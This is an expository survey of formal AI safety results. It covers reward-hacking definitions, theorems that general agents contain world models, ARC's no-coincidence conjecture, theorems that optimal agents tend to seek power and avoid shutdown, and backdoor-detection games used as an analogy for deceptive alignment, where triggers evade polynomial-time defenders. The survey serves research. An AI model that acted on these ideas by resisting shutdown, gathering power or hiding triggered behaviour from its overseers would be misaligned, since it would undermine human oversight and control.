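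*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking by comparing far fewer policies. The definition starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. The three-action proxy is not hackable under this definition, because the policy that maximises it always takes A, which is the best action. Whether this proxy counts as hackable therefore depends on which of two reasonable definitions is used.

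### World models and the set of goals

Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970) shows, under several strong assumptions, that a controller which minimises the entropy of its environment must follow a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby treat the policy itself as the model, so the theorem is supposed to show that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that it proves much less, because the policy could be to take the same action in every state, which would give an observer no information about the environment.

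Richens and colleagues define a world model more strictly, as a table of approximate transition probabilities, which give the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. Someone with an accurate table could simulate the environment.

The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and at least two actions. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action and does not change over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent always knows which state it is in and chooses its actions deterministically.

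A simple goal is to reach one of a given set of states, or to take a given action in one of them, either now, at the next step or eventually. A goal of depth n is a sequence of n simple goals. An agent meets a composite goal by completing any one of several sequences. For instance, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault.

The agent is competent to depth n with failure rate δ if, for every composite goal of depth at most n, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best that any agent could achieve. For n greater than 1, Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with

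|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.068 for n = 101 and 0.0068 for n = 10,001. If δ = 0.9, the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but the error is still at most 0.21 for n = 101. For any δ below 1, the bound shrinks towards zero as n grows.

The proof treats the agent's choice of action as a bet. Suppose an observer wants to know how often pressing a button opens a certain door. The observer gives the agent a composite goal with two alternatives. The agent first steps left or right, then presses the button 50 times. If it stepped left, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times. If it stepped right, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. The agent's first step shows which outcome it is betting on.

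When k is small, a perfect agent steps right. As the observer raises k, the agent switches to the left once k reaches the median number of openings, which is 15 if the true probability is 0.3. Dividing 15 by the 50 presses recovers that probability. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but its failure rate limits how far off the switch can be. Each press involves two simple goals, pressing the button and getting the required result, so the 50 presses and the first step give a depth of 101.

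This procedure uses only a small fraction of the goals in the theorem. Richens and colleagues note that about n well-chosen goals are enough for each probability. Requiring competence at every goal of depth n makes the theorem easy to state, but it then applies to fewer agents than the proof allows.

They also tested the procedure on agents that broke the theorem's condition. The environment had 20 states and 5 actions, and the agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. But many had low regret on average, and the estimates were still fairly accurate. With goals built from 50 attempts, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps to 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. These agents planned with an explicit world model, which the procedure had no access to. The experiment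 therefore shows that the procedure can recover a world model an agent already has, but it does not test whether agents built without one acquire it.

### Why one-step goals are not enough

An agent can be optimal for every one-step goal even if no transition probability can be determined from its policy. Richens and colleagues proved this for goals that require the next state to belong to a target set. An optimal agent for these goals only needs to know which action is most likely to reach the target set, not the probability that the action will reach it.

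Suppose an agent has two actions that might open a door. In one environment they open it with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1, and in another with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8. In both, the optimal agent takes the first action when its goal is to open the door and the second when its goal is to keep it shut. Its policy is the same in both environments, so no procedure could infer from the policy whether the first action opens the door 20% or 90% of the time. The proof uses a simpler case, in which all actions have the same effect and any policy is optimal.

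Longer goals are more informative because they test a probability against a known number. For example, the choice between "at most 15 openings in 50" and "more than 15" depends on whether the probability is above or below about 0.3. One-step goals only test one unknown probability against another, so the set of goals has to include longer goals like this one, and adding more one-step goals would not help.

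### What changed in 2026

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. The limit comes from the betting argument. An agent that tosses a fair coin for its first step wins at least half as often as the best agent on every bet, but its coin tosses contain no information about the door.

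Cifuentes also reduced the number of goals. A deterministic agent only needs to be competent at goals with two alternatives, such as "the door opens 15 times in a row, or stays shut 50 times in a row", and the error then shrinks faster, roughly as (log n)/n. But these goals are extremely hard to achieve. If the door opens with probability 0.3, it stays shut 50 times in a row about once in 56 million attempts. The condition still applies to such goals because the failure rate is relative to the best possible agent, but nobody could check it by counting successes.

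More surprisingly, Cifuentes's theorem extends to agents that cannot see the true state, even if every state looks the same to them. After its first step, such an agent can act at random, because there is no deadline and it will eventually press the button often enough. It only has to know which bet to take. The goals still refer to the true states, so the agent may achieve a goal without knowing it. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes, and might fail if slow agents were penalized.

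*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces competence at every goal with low average regret over a family of test goals. This requirement is more realistic but gives a weaker conclusion. For one choice of a free constant in the theorem, the average error is at most about 1.73/√N + 1.5d, plus a small term that vanishes as N grows, where N is the number of attempts in each test and d is the average regret. With d = 0.02, the bound never falls below 0.03, however long the tests are. The bound of Richens and colleagues has no such floor, because they don't allow their agent to fail completely at even one goal.

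Nayebi also studied agents with a limited view, but used tests that refer to observations. Different hidden environments can then produce the same observations, so good performance no longer determines the transition probabilities. To perform well, the agent's memory must still distinguish between histories when the tests depend on the difference. Cifuentes's goals refer to hidden states, so the two results are consistent.

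A statement can also range over environments instead of goals. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) compares the world-model theorem with a 2024 result by Richens and Everitt, which shows that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if it keeps performing well under many different interventions on its environment. Richens and colleagues explain why such an agent must learn more than one that pursues many goals in a fixed environment. If two features of the environment always change together, the transition probabilities may not show which one causes the other. An agent in a fixed environment never needs to know this, but an agent that has to cope when somebody alters one of the features does.

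Richens and colleagues proved that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the transition probabilities, but neither this result nor the other theorems show that the agent uses this information to plan.

### The order of quantifiers

"Every lock has a key" is a much weaker claim than "one key opens every lock", because it allows a different key for each lock. Claims about AI systems can be ambiguous between these two forms. "We can find out what a model knows" could mean that one method works for all models, or that for each model some method works.

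Richens and colleagues proved the stronger kind of claim. One fixed algorithm recovers the transition probabilities from the agent's policy alone, for every agent that meets their condition and every environment they allow. If the algorithm could depend on the agent and the environment, the claim would be trivial, because the correct probabilities could be written into the algorithm to any desired accuracy. This would work even for the one-step agents, whose policies reveal nothing about those probabilities.

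Interpretability researchers face a practical version of this problem when they use probes, small models trained to read information from a network's internal activity. They fit each probe to a particular agent and environment, so, as Richens and colleagues note, it can be unclear whether the knowledge is in the agent, the probe or the two together.

The two theorems of Skalse and colleagues also differ in the order of their quantifiers. Every finite set of policies, apart from the degenerate cases, has some interesting unhackable proxy, but no single interesting proxy is unhackable for every finite set. In the three-action example, the proxy 1, 1, 0 is unhackable for the three deterministic policies. Adding the 70/30 mixture of A and C makes it hackable, because B scores higher than the mixture on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Lowering the proxy for B to 0.7 makes the two tie on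 the proxy, which makes it unhackable again, but adding a 60/40 mixture makes it hackable once more.

The no-coincidence conjecture combines both quantifier orders. It requires one verifier for all circuits but allows a different advice string for each circuit that has the property P. If the verifier could also depend on the circuit, the conjecture would be trivially true, because we could choose a verifier that accepts only that circuit. If the advice had to be the same for all circuits of a given size, it couldn't describe what is special about any one of them.

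## Worst case or typical case: what "most" refers to

The first condition of the no-coincidence conjecture is a worst-case claim, since every circuit with the improbable property P must have an advice string that the verifier V accepts. The second is a weaker, typical-case claim, since V only has to reject 99% of random circuits. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) believes the conjecture with this 1% allowance but thinks it would be false without it.

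Without the allowance, no circuit that lacks P could have an accepted advice string, so any accepted string would be a certificate for P. Since checking P is coNP-hard, NP would then equal coNP, which ARC, like most complexity theorists, does not believe.

### Why the last 1% matters

Hilton explains the gap by pointing out that 99% of random objects look random, but not all of them do. In a string of ten million random bits, the share of zeros will almost certainly lie between 49.9% and 50.1%. Fewer than one string in a billion falls outside that range. But a string of ten million zeros is possible, and a claim about all strings has to cover it.

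A verifier that may never make a mistake must determine whether each circuit has P. With the 1% allowance, V can accept any circuit that looks odd, because odd circuits are a tiny share of random ones. Hilton suggests that V could start by counting the different types of gate and flag any circuit whose proportions differ too much from what chance would produce. This would catch the circuit that flips all its input bits, which does have P. It would also catch many circuits that lack P, but the 1% allowance covers those errors.

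ARC is not committed to the 99% figure. One of its researchers called it a lazy way to state a bold conjecture without working out the details, and suspected that V could reject all but an exponentially small fraction of random circuits. The conjecture could instead require V to reject a fraction 1 − ε of them, for any ε above zero, and let V run longer as ε shrinks. When ε is small enough, this becomes the worst-case claim. ARC's distribution contains fewer than 10^70,000 circuits at n = 20, so an ε below 10^(−70,000) allows no exceptions. How far the conjecture is from NP = coNP therefore depends on how quickly V's running time grows as ε shrinks.

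### Shrinking the exceptions

One reader of ARC's post found a way to raise the 99% arbitrarily close to 100%, given an extra assumption. Call a circuit a false positive if it lacks P but V accepts it with some advice. That advice and an input that shows P fails together form a short certificate that the circuit is a false positive, so deciding whether a circuit is a false positive is in NP. Deciding whether a circuit lacks P is as hard as any problem in NP, so an efficient translation f can turn each circuit C into a circuit f(C) that lacks P exactly when C is a false positive.

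The new verifier takes two advice strings and accepts C only if V accepts both C and f(C). If C has P, it is not a false positive, so f(C) also has P and V accepts both. If C is a false positive, f(C) lacks P, so V may reject f(C) even though it accepts C. The new verifier therefore makes no mistakes that V doesn't, and it may reject some of V's false positives.

It might also correct none, if V wrongly accepts f(C) every time. The extra assumption, called Reduction-Regularity, rules this out. It says that for some fixed δ above zero, one can always find a translation that sends at least a fraction δ of the false positives to circuits that the current verifier rejects. Each round then multiplies the share of false positives by at most 1 − δ, and after m rounds the share is at most

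0.01 × (1 − δ)^m.

If δ is one half, ten rounds reduce the share from 1% to about 1 in 100,000.

The drawback is that f(C) can be much larger than C. Suppose each translation squares the size of the circuit, and V originally takes s² steps on a circuit of size s. After ten rounds, the verifier takes about s^2,048 steps. That is still polynomial time, but no computer could run it on any circuit of interest. The estimate is also optimistic, because it assumes that later translations increase the circuit's size no more steeply than the first.

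The reader who proposed the argument thought the assumption might fail because V accepts a false positive for having some structure that V associates with P, and the translation might carry that structure over to f(C). The reader thought that translating through another hard problem would probably remove the structure, and suggested testing this by experiment. Hilton replied that it wasn't clear why the assumption should be true. Hilton found the amplified conjecture plausible if the resources required are allowed to grow exponentially in 1/ε, and said that proving it without the assumption would do little to lower confidence in the original.

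A much faster amplification would be a problem for ARC. If V's running time grew only in proportion to log(1/ε), ε could be smaller than a single circuit's share of all circuits, and V would still run in polynomial time. The conjecture would then be equivalent to NP = coNP. An ARC researcher thought it unlikely that anyone could show this easily.

Either answer to the original conjecture would be hard to prove. If NP equals coNP, a verifier with no false positives exists, so refuting the conjecture would also prove that the two classes differ, which nobody knows how to do. ARC suspects that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics cannot prove it. The first condition covers every circuit with P, and it may be impossible to rule out circuits that have P by luck. ARC still thinks someone could find a particular verifier that very probably works.

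### A distribution for random networks

A typical-case claim, unlike a worst-case claim, requires a distribution, and the choice of distribution can determine whether the claim is interesting. When Hilton and colleagues looked for estimators that outperform random sampling, their result on compositions of linear operators covered the worst case, while their result on logical formulas covered only random formulas.

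Dunbar and Aaronson met this problem when they tried to restate the no-coincidence conjecture for neural networks. Each layer of a network computes weighted sums of the numbers from the previous layer and applies an activation function σ to each sum. Before training, the weights are random, usually drawn from a Gaussian distribution. Dunbar and Aaronson wanted random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, so that the networks behave like random functions.

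They proved that, for wide networks with suitably scaled weights, the outputs approach independence as the number of layers grows exactly when the activation function σ is nonlinear and has mean zero. Mean zero here means that E[σ(z)] = 0 when z follows a standard Gaussian. The function tanh, an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1, qualifies because its positive and negative values cancel. The popular function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, does not qualify because its mean is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. Subtracting this mean from its output makes it qualify.

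The proof follows two inputs through the network and tracks the correlation k between the sums they produce. If k is zero at one layer, then at the next it is

E[σ(z)]² / E[σ(z)²].

For ReLU this is about 0.16/0.5, or 0.32, so even two unrelated inputs become correlated after one layer. If σ has mean zero, the fraction is zero and unrelated inputs stay unrelated. Dunbar and Aaronson proved that every other correlation strictly between −1 and 1 then shrinks towards zero, provided σ is nonlinear. The function σ(z) = z has mean zero too, but it leaves every correlation as it was. Here is what their formula gives for two inputs that start with a correlation of 0.5:

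| Layers passed | Plain ReLU | Shifted ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.29 |

In a very deep network with plain ReLU, the correlation approaches 1, so all inputs of the same length give nearly the same output. The same sort of collapse spoiled ARC's early drafts about circuits.

Dunbar and Aaronson's version of the conjecture therefore uses tanh. The network has n inputs, n outputs, n neurons per layer and a depth proportional to log n. It has the property if no input of 1s and −1s makes all n outputs negative. The verifier must meet the same two conditions as in ARC's version. Dunbar and Aaronson call this the "correct" analogue of ARC's conjecture (the quotation marks are theirs) and are agnostic about whether it is true. They think that if a conjecture of this kind were true, it would be evidence that rare behaviours leave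 detectable structure, and that if it were false, it would suggest that inscrutable circuits can be common, including inside AI models.

As stated, though, their property does not seem to be rare. There are 2ⁿ possible inputs. Each has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of giving an all-negative output, since the random weights make every output number equally likely to be positive or negative, so a random network has one all-negative output on average. If the outputs behave as if they were independent, about 1/e (37%) of random networks have none. The verifier has to accept all of those networks, so it cannot reject 99% of random networks, and the conjecture is false for a reason unrelated to explanations.

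A natural repair is to look at only half of the output numbers. With n = 20, about a million inputs would then each have a chance of 1 in 1,024, the same figures as in ARC's version at n = 10. But the theorem is too weak to prove that the repaired property is rare. Dunbar and Aaronson can establish only polynomially small dependence between outputs for networks, whereas they note that random reversible circuits have exponentially small dependence. An error of, say, 1 in n² is far too large to bound the probability of an event that occurs with a chance of 1 in 2^(n/2).

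With plain ReLU, the original property would be common for a different reason. A very deep network that gives nearly the same output for every input has only about a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of ever producing an all-negative output. For n = 10, about 99.9% of such networks would therefore have the property.

### "Most goals lead to power-seeking"

Many researchers worry that capable AI agents will seek power whatever their goals, because having resources and staying switched on help with almost any goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this worry into theorems about reinforcement learning. They considered agents that follow an optimal policy in an environment with finitely many states, and asked which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

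There are infinitely many reward functions, so counting them directly doesn't work. One could choose a probability distribution over them, but the result would depend on that choice. Turner and colleagues note that some distributions even give the most power to a state that the agent can never leave. They therefore start from any reward function and look at all its permutations, which assign the same list of values to the states in a different order. "Most" reward functions favour option B over option A if, for every starting list of values, at least as many permutations favour B as favour A.

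Suppose an agent can go left, where there is one final outcome, or right, where it can choose among three. Let the values be 10, 6, 3 and 0. There are 24 ways to assign them to the four outcomes, and the agent goes left only if the 10 is on the left. That happens in 6 of the 24 cases, so going right is optimal for three quarters of the permutations.

The particular numbers don't matter. If an assignment makes left strictly better, swapping the left value with any of the three on the right moves the best outcome to the right. The three possible swaps give three different assignments, and no two starting assignments lead to the same one. So at least three permutations favour right for every one that favours left. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved the general n-to-1 version in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. Ties can only make the majority larger. With the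 values 10, 10, 0 and 0, left is never strictly better, because whenever it has one 10, the other is on the right.

Shutdown is like the single outcome on the left, since an agent that has shut down cannot reach any other outcome. Turner and colleagues proved that agents maximising their long-run average reward tend not to end up in any given state where they could stay for ever, and concluded that such agents tend to avoid shutdown. In their Pac-Man example, going left means immediate death, while the other directions keep thousands of possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although few of them resemble the game's real score.

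Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent starting there could do on average across many reward functions. If each outcome's value is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent with one available outcome gets 1/2 on average, an agent that can choose between two gets 2/3, and an agent that can choose among three gets 3/4. But the action that leads to more power is not always optimal for most goals. In one example, one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and the other to a state with power 2/3, yet the second action is optimal with probability 2/3.

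The argument also applies to agents that aren't optimal. Turner and Tadepalli showed that it works for any decision procedure that one can redirect by permuting its parameters. One of their examples takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death if the number is 1 and survival otherwise. Five of the six settings lead to survival, although nothing in the procedure resembles a goal. The theorem doesn't cover a procedure that always chooses death, whatever its settings. To apply the theorem to a real training method, one would have to show that changing the method's settings redirects the agents it produces.

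### Who draws the goals?

An obvious objection is that nobody chooses an AI system's goals by shuffling values among outcomes. Turner and colleagues concede in a footnote that a claim about "most" permutations weights them all equally, and that some may be more likely in practice. They also say that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, although they think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

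Weighting the assignments unequally can reverse the conclusion. In the example with four outcomes, suppose the designers' efforts make each of the 6 assignments that favour left nine times as likely as each of the 18 that favour right. The agent then goes left with probability 54/72, or 75%. The theorem still holds, because it is about the number of permutations, but it no longer predicts what the agent will do.

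The count also depends on how the modeller divides up the outcomes. Three quarters of the permutations avoid the outcome on the left, but three quarters also avoid any particular outcome on the right. Most permutations favour staying on because the modeller counts it as three outcomes and shutdown as one. If the agent could shut down in any of three rooms, and the modeller counted each as a separate outcome, that majority would disappear. This objection is weaker when shutdown leaves the agent with no choice about what happens next.

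Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to account for training by replacing the set of all goals with a "training-compatible goal set", which contains every reward function under which the agent's actions in training were the best available. Training rules out many goals, but it does not determine what the agent values in states it never visited.

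Suppose the trained agent is in a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on, and carrying on would let it reach n states that it could keep returning to. If a compatible goal favours shutdown, swapping the value of the shutdown state with the value of one of these n states produces a goal that favours carrying on, because the agent visits the shutdown state only once but can collect the other reward repeatedly. The new goal is still compatible with training, because the swap affects only states the agent never visited in training. There are n such swaps, so at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals avoid shutdown, setting ties aside. For n = 3 this is three quarters again, and for n = 99 it is 99%.

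Krakovna and Kramar make the simplifying assumption that rewards are never negative. An agent that lost a point for every step it stayed on might prefer shutdown. They also assume that the agent values later rewards nearly as much as early ones, that it cannot get from the new situation to any state it saw in training, and that it never saw the shutdown state in training. The theorem therefore does not cover an agent whose training included shutdown.

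The argument depends mainly on the assumption that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. This answers part of the objection, since the distribution now takes account of what the agent learned, but it treats everything that training left open as random. Krakovna and Kramar's own example suggests that real training is more orderly. In the game CoinRun, an agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Levels with a moved coin count as unvisited states, so the compatible set includes goals that assign them all sorts of values, and a goal drawn at random from that set would give the agent no particular reason to run to the end. The agent did learn an unintended goal, as Krakovna and Kramar feared, but it was a simple and predictable one. Whether agents would generalise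 from their training to favour or resist shutdown is an empirical question that counting permutations cannot answer.

Philosophers have also questioned the step from these theorems to real agents. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes two such critics, Gallow (2024) and Thorstad (2024). Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are useful for most purposes but does not think power-seeking is one of them. Thorstad argues that the theorems neither show what they purport to show nor lend strong support to worries about catastrophe. In Tarsney's view, both critics mainly argue that the claim that agents seek power by default lacks support, and neither offers a full case that it is false.

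Tarsney tries to preserve the part of the claim that is right. The earlier theorems make substantial assumptions about the environment and assume that agents add up rewards over time. Tarsney instead uses finite decision trees with choices, chance events and at least three final outcomes. The agent can assign any utilities to those outcomes, and it maximises expected utility. A "randomly generated" goal comes from a distribution that doesn't rule out any region of possible utilities and is symmetric, meaning that swapping utilities between outcomes never changes the probability.

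Symmetry here represents ignorance about what the agent wants. It is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about the agent, but a developer who has trained and tested the agent knows more. Tarsney does not defend the whole argument for catastrophic risk, and is unsure whether unwanted default tendencies will be hard to remove.

Within this framework, Tarsney finds that power is a convergent instrumental goal, meaning one that is useful for a wide range of final goals. But no such goal can rank every pair of options. Symmetry alone does not determine what most goals favour. Suppose an agent can have outcome A for certain, or toss a fair coin between B and C. If its utilities are 1, 0 and 0 in a random order, the coin toss is better with probability 2/3, because the good outcome is probably B or C. If they are 1, 1 and 0, A is better with probability 2/3. Both ways of drawing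 goals are symmetric, but they give opposite results. They would still do so if all other utilities had small probabilities, as Tarsney's second condition requires.

In the same case, neither option satisfies the permutation definition, which requires a majority for every list of values, because one list produces a majority for the coin toss and the other a majority for A. Turner and colleagues' "most" is a strict standard, and there may be many real choices in which no option meets it.

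Tarsney thinks predictions are safer for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Suppose one option would let an agent bring about any outcome it liked without losing anything. No other option could then give it a higher expected utility, whatever its goals were. In this extreme case, the prediction holds for all goals rather than most, so the dispute about the distribution no longer matters. If the attempt might fail, or if failure would leave the agent worse off, whether the option is best depends on the agent's goals again.

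## Efficiency requirements: who must be able to compute what

A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on certain inputs, called triggers, and normally on almost all others. It seems plausible that a careful enough defender could detect one. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) turns this intuition into a game with exact rules. For one large class of models, a defender with unlimited computing power almost always wins, but a defender limited to polynomial time can do little better than guess at random if certain cryptographic tools exist.

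The game is meant as an analogy for deceptive alignment. The triggers correspond to rare inputs that a deceptive system would take as evidence that it is no longer in training.

### The rules of the game

Both players know a class of functions that take n bits and output 0 or 1. A round has four steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an original function f from the class.
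2. Chance draws the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the class. It must disagree with f on x*, but may disagree on a random input with probability at most ε.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a new random input, or f* with the trigger. The defender has to work out which.

The defender sees a full description of the function and can draw more random inputs, but never sees the other function. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if a single strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. This definition is worst-case over the distribution and the two functions, but typical-case over the trigger.

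The order of the steps matters. Suppose the class consists of the functions that output 1 on exactly one input, and all inputs are equally likely. The trigger will almost certainly differ from the input where f outputs 1, so the attacker must choose the f* that outputs 1 on the trigger. The defender wins nearly every round by rejecting whenever the output is 1.

Suppose the attacker knows the trigger before choosing f. The attacker can pick an f that outputs 1 only on the trigger, and an f* that outputs 1 only on some other random input. Either way, the defender receives a function that outputs 1 on a single random input, along with an unrelated random input, so no strategy can do better than random guessing. An attacker who chose the trigger could do the same.

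According to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the random trigger is also the weakest part of the analogy. A deceptive system's triggers are not drawn at random, because they depend on its own reasoning about whether it is in training. ARC assumed a random trigger because some asymmetry between f and f* is necessary, and the real asymmetry is hard to formalise.

### A defender with unlimited computing power

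Without computing limits, the outcome depends on the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension of the class, which measures how flexible the class is. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label with every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. The class of functions that output 1 on exactly one input has VC dimension 1, because its functions can give any one input either label, but none labels two inputs 1. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters.

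Christiano and colleagues proved that, for a class of VC dimension d, some defender wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, while an attacker can limit any defender to a probability of at most 1 − (d − 1)ε/2. These bounds apply only above one half, because the defender can always win half the time by guessing. If d = 1,000 and ε = 0.000001, the best defender wins between 98.5% and 99.95% of rounds. If ε = 0.001 instead, the attacker can limit every defender to about 50%. The defender's probability of winning therefore approaches 1 only when ε is small compared with 1/d.

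The attacker's half of the proof uses d inputs on which the class contains every pattern. If f is a random pattern on those inputs, changing only its value on the trigger gives another random pattern, so the defender cannot tell whether f was changed. The rules allow this change if each of the d inputs has probability at most ε.

The defender relearns the function by labeling a batch of random inputs with the function supplied, learning a new function from them, and evaluating the new function on the suspect input. After repeating this with fresh batches, the defender takes a majority vote and rejects the input if the vote disagrees with the function supplied. Each batch must be large enough to learn from but small enough to probably miss every input on which f and f* disagree. In the example with ε at one in a million, a batch of 200,000 inputs contains such an input with probability at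 most 20%, and the learner's error rate is at most 0.5%. The strategy needs a random trigger because an attacker who could choose the trigger could pick an input that the learner gets wrong.

ARC thinks ε would usually be small enough for deceptive alignment. If a deceptive model and a cooperative one disagreed more often than about once in d inputs, ordinary training would run into the disagreements and remove them. But ARC doubts that relearning would help, because whatever made the first model deceptive would probably affect the new models too.

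### A defender limited to polynomial time

The learner in that proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues therefore call a class efficiently defendable if a defender can win with probability 1 − δ in time polynomial in n and 1/δ, whenever ε is below some fixed inverse polynomial in the same quantities. Without that restriction on ε, even unlimited computing power would not be enough to win with that probability.

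A class is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can learn a good approximation to any function in it from random labelled examples, whatever the distribution. Every such class is efficiently defendable, because the defender can use this algorithm in the majority vote.

The converse, that every defendable class is efficiently learnable, is false in a model where every program can consult the same vast table of random bits. Christiano and colleagues took 2ⁿ functions, each with its own random outputs. No efficient algorithm can learn them, but any two disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no legal f* and the defender wins by always accepting. The class is defendable only because nobody can insert a backdoor, so the counterexample is trivial.

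To repair the example, they added functions that each override one of the random functions on a single input. Each added function's description lists that input. Backdoors now exist, and the defender detects them by checking whether the suspect input is the listed one. The example is still contrived. They had no natural class that was efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable, though they suggested circuits of logarithmic depth as a candidate.

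### Why circuits defeat an efficient defender

The negative result concerns circuits of polynomial size and assumes that two cryptographic tools exist. One is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The other is an indistinguishability obfuscator, an efficient program that rewrites circuits without changing what they compute. If two circuits of the same size compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can determine which one a rewritten version came from. In 2021, cryptographers constructed an obfuscator from well-studied hardness assumptions.

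Christiano and colleagues proved that if both tools exist, no polynomial-time defender can win noticeably more than half the rounds, even when f and f* disagree on only one of the 2ⁿ inputs. The proof compares f and f* with a third circuit, which computes the same function as f but has the same form as f*. Obfuscation makes the third circuit indistinguishable from f. The third circuit differs from f* in a single output bit, which looks random to any efficient observer without a secret key. So no efficient observer can tell f from f*.

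A defender with unlimited computing time could easily win the same game. For example, there are at most 2^10,000 circuits that take 100 input bits and can be described in 10,000 bits, so the VC dimension of this class is at most 10,000. With ε = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the relearning strategy fails less than once in 10²⁴ rounds. A defender with limited computing time therefore has enough information to spot the trigger, but not enough time to extract it.

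The theorem needs some hardness assumption. If P equalled NP, a defender could quickly find a small circuit that fits any batch of examples. That would be enough to learn circuits efficiently, and therefore to defend them. So an unconditional proof that circuits are not efficiently defendable would also prove that P ≠ NP.

ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the circuits in the proof. It still takes the result seriously because trained networks are already obfuscated in an informal sense, since people mostly can't understand their inner workings. A defender with the secret key could easily detect the trigger, so ARC hopes that watching the training process might help in a similar way.

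The result also depends on letting the attacker choose any circuit. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studied attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training data. If training installs a trigger rule this way, it has learned the rule from labelled examples, so a defender with as many examples can run the same training and recover the rule about as accurately. A rule too hard to learn cannot get into the model this way, so obfuscation gives the attacker no advantage.

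Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, giving the attacker and defender the same number of examples. One rule depended on a single secret position in a list of 16 numbers. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attackers' models followed this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders recovered it with 85% to 93%. For a second rule, which combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, accuracy stayed at about 50% for both sides.

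The theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggers. Someone worried about deceptive alignment has no such examples, and obtaining them may be most of the problem. Kaneko states explicitly that recovering a rule from examples is a different task from detecting that a backdoor exists.

### A defence that costs one run of the model

A decision tree reads one input bit at a time, and each bit's value leads either to another bit or to a leaf, which gives the output. Christiano and colleagues showed that when all inputs are equally likely, the defender can simply follow the suspect input through the tree and reject it if the path reads too many different bits.

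Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the defender wants 99% confidence. The defender then rejects any input whose path tests 17 or more bits. A random input reaches any given leaf at that depth with probability at most 1 in 131,072 (2¹⁷), so the original tree sends fewer than 1% of inputs to such leaves.

The backdoored tree, by contrast, almost always needs a long path for the trigger. If both trees read at most 16 bits of the trigger, at least one input in 2³² (about 4.3 billion) would follow the same two paths, and the trees would disagree on every such input. The theorem rules this out by requiring ε to be below one in 10 billion. At least one of the two paths must therefore be longer, and a random trigger is unlikely to follow a long path in the original tree.

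The defence takes about as long as running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues did not know whether anyone could efficiently learn these trees from random examples alone. A defender who has the tree can run it on any input they choose, which makes efficient learning possible, but learning this way still takes many runs.

Christiano and colleagues call the defence mechanistic because it looks at how the tree reached its output. They hope such defences would carry over to deceptive alignment better than relearning would, but they have few examples. Thomas Read found a counterexample to one candidate defence for formulas built from logic gates, which flags any input that gives some gate an improbable combination of values. In the counterexample, two formulas disagree on a single input, but every gate in the backdoored one receives every combination at least an eighth of the time.

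### When the attacker chooses the trigger

Earlier theorems seem to rule out detection altogether. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) considered an attacker who can use a secret key to change any input slightly so that the model gives a different output. The defender receives a model but no suspect input, and has to say whether the model contains a backdoor.

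"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that no polynomial-time defender can tell whether a network trained with random Fourier features has a backdoor, even with access to all the weights and training data. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard. A second theorem covers every training method and assumes only that one-way functions exist, but its defender can only query the model.

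These results are compatible with the positive results about the game because the defenders have different tasks. Deciding whether a model has any trigger may require searching an enormous number of inputs, while the defender in the game only has to judge one given input. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a defence that works once the input is given, by averaging the model's outputs over randomly perturbed copies of it. This takes only a constant number of runs, but it neutralises only changes below a known size, and the guarantee that the model stays accurate assumes that the correct answers vary smoothly.

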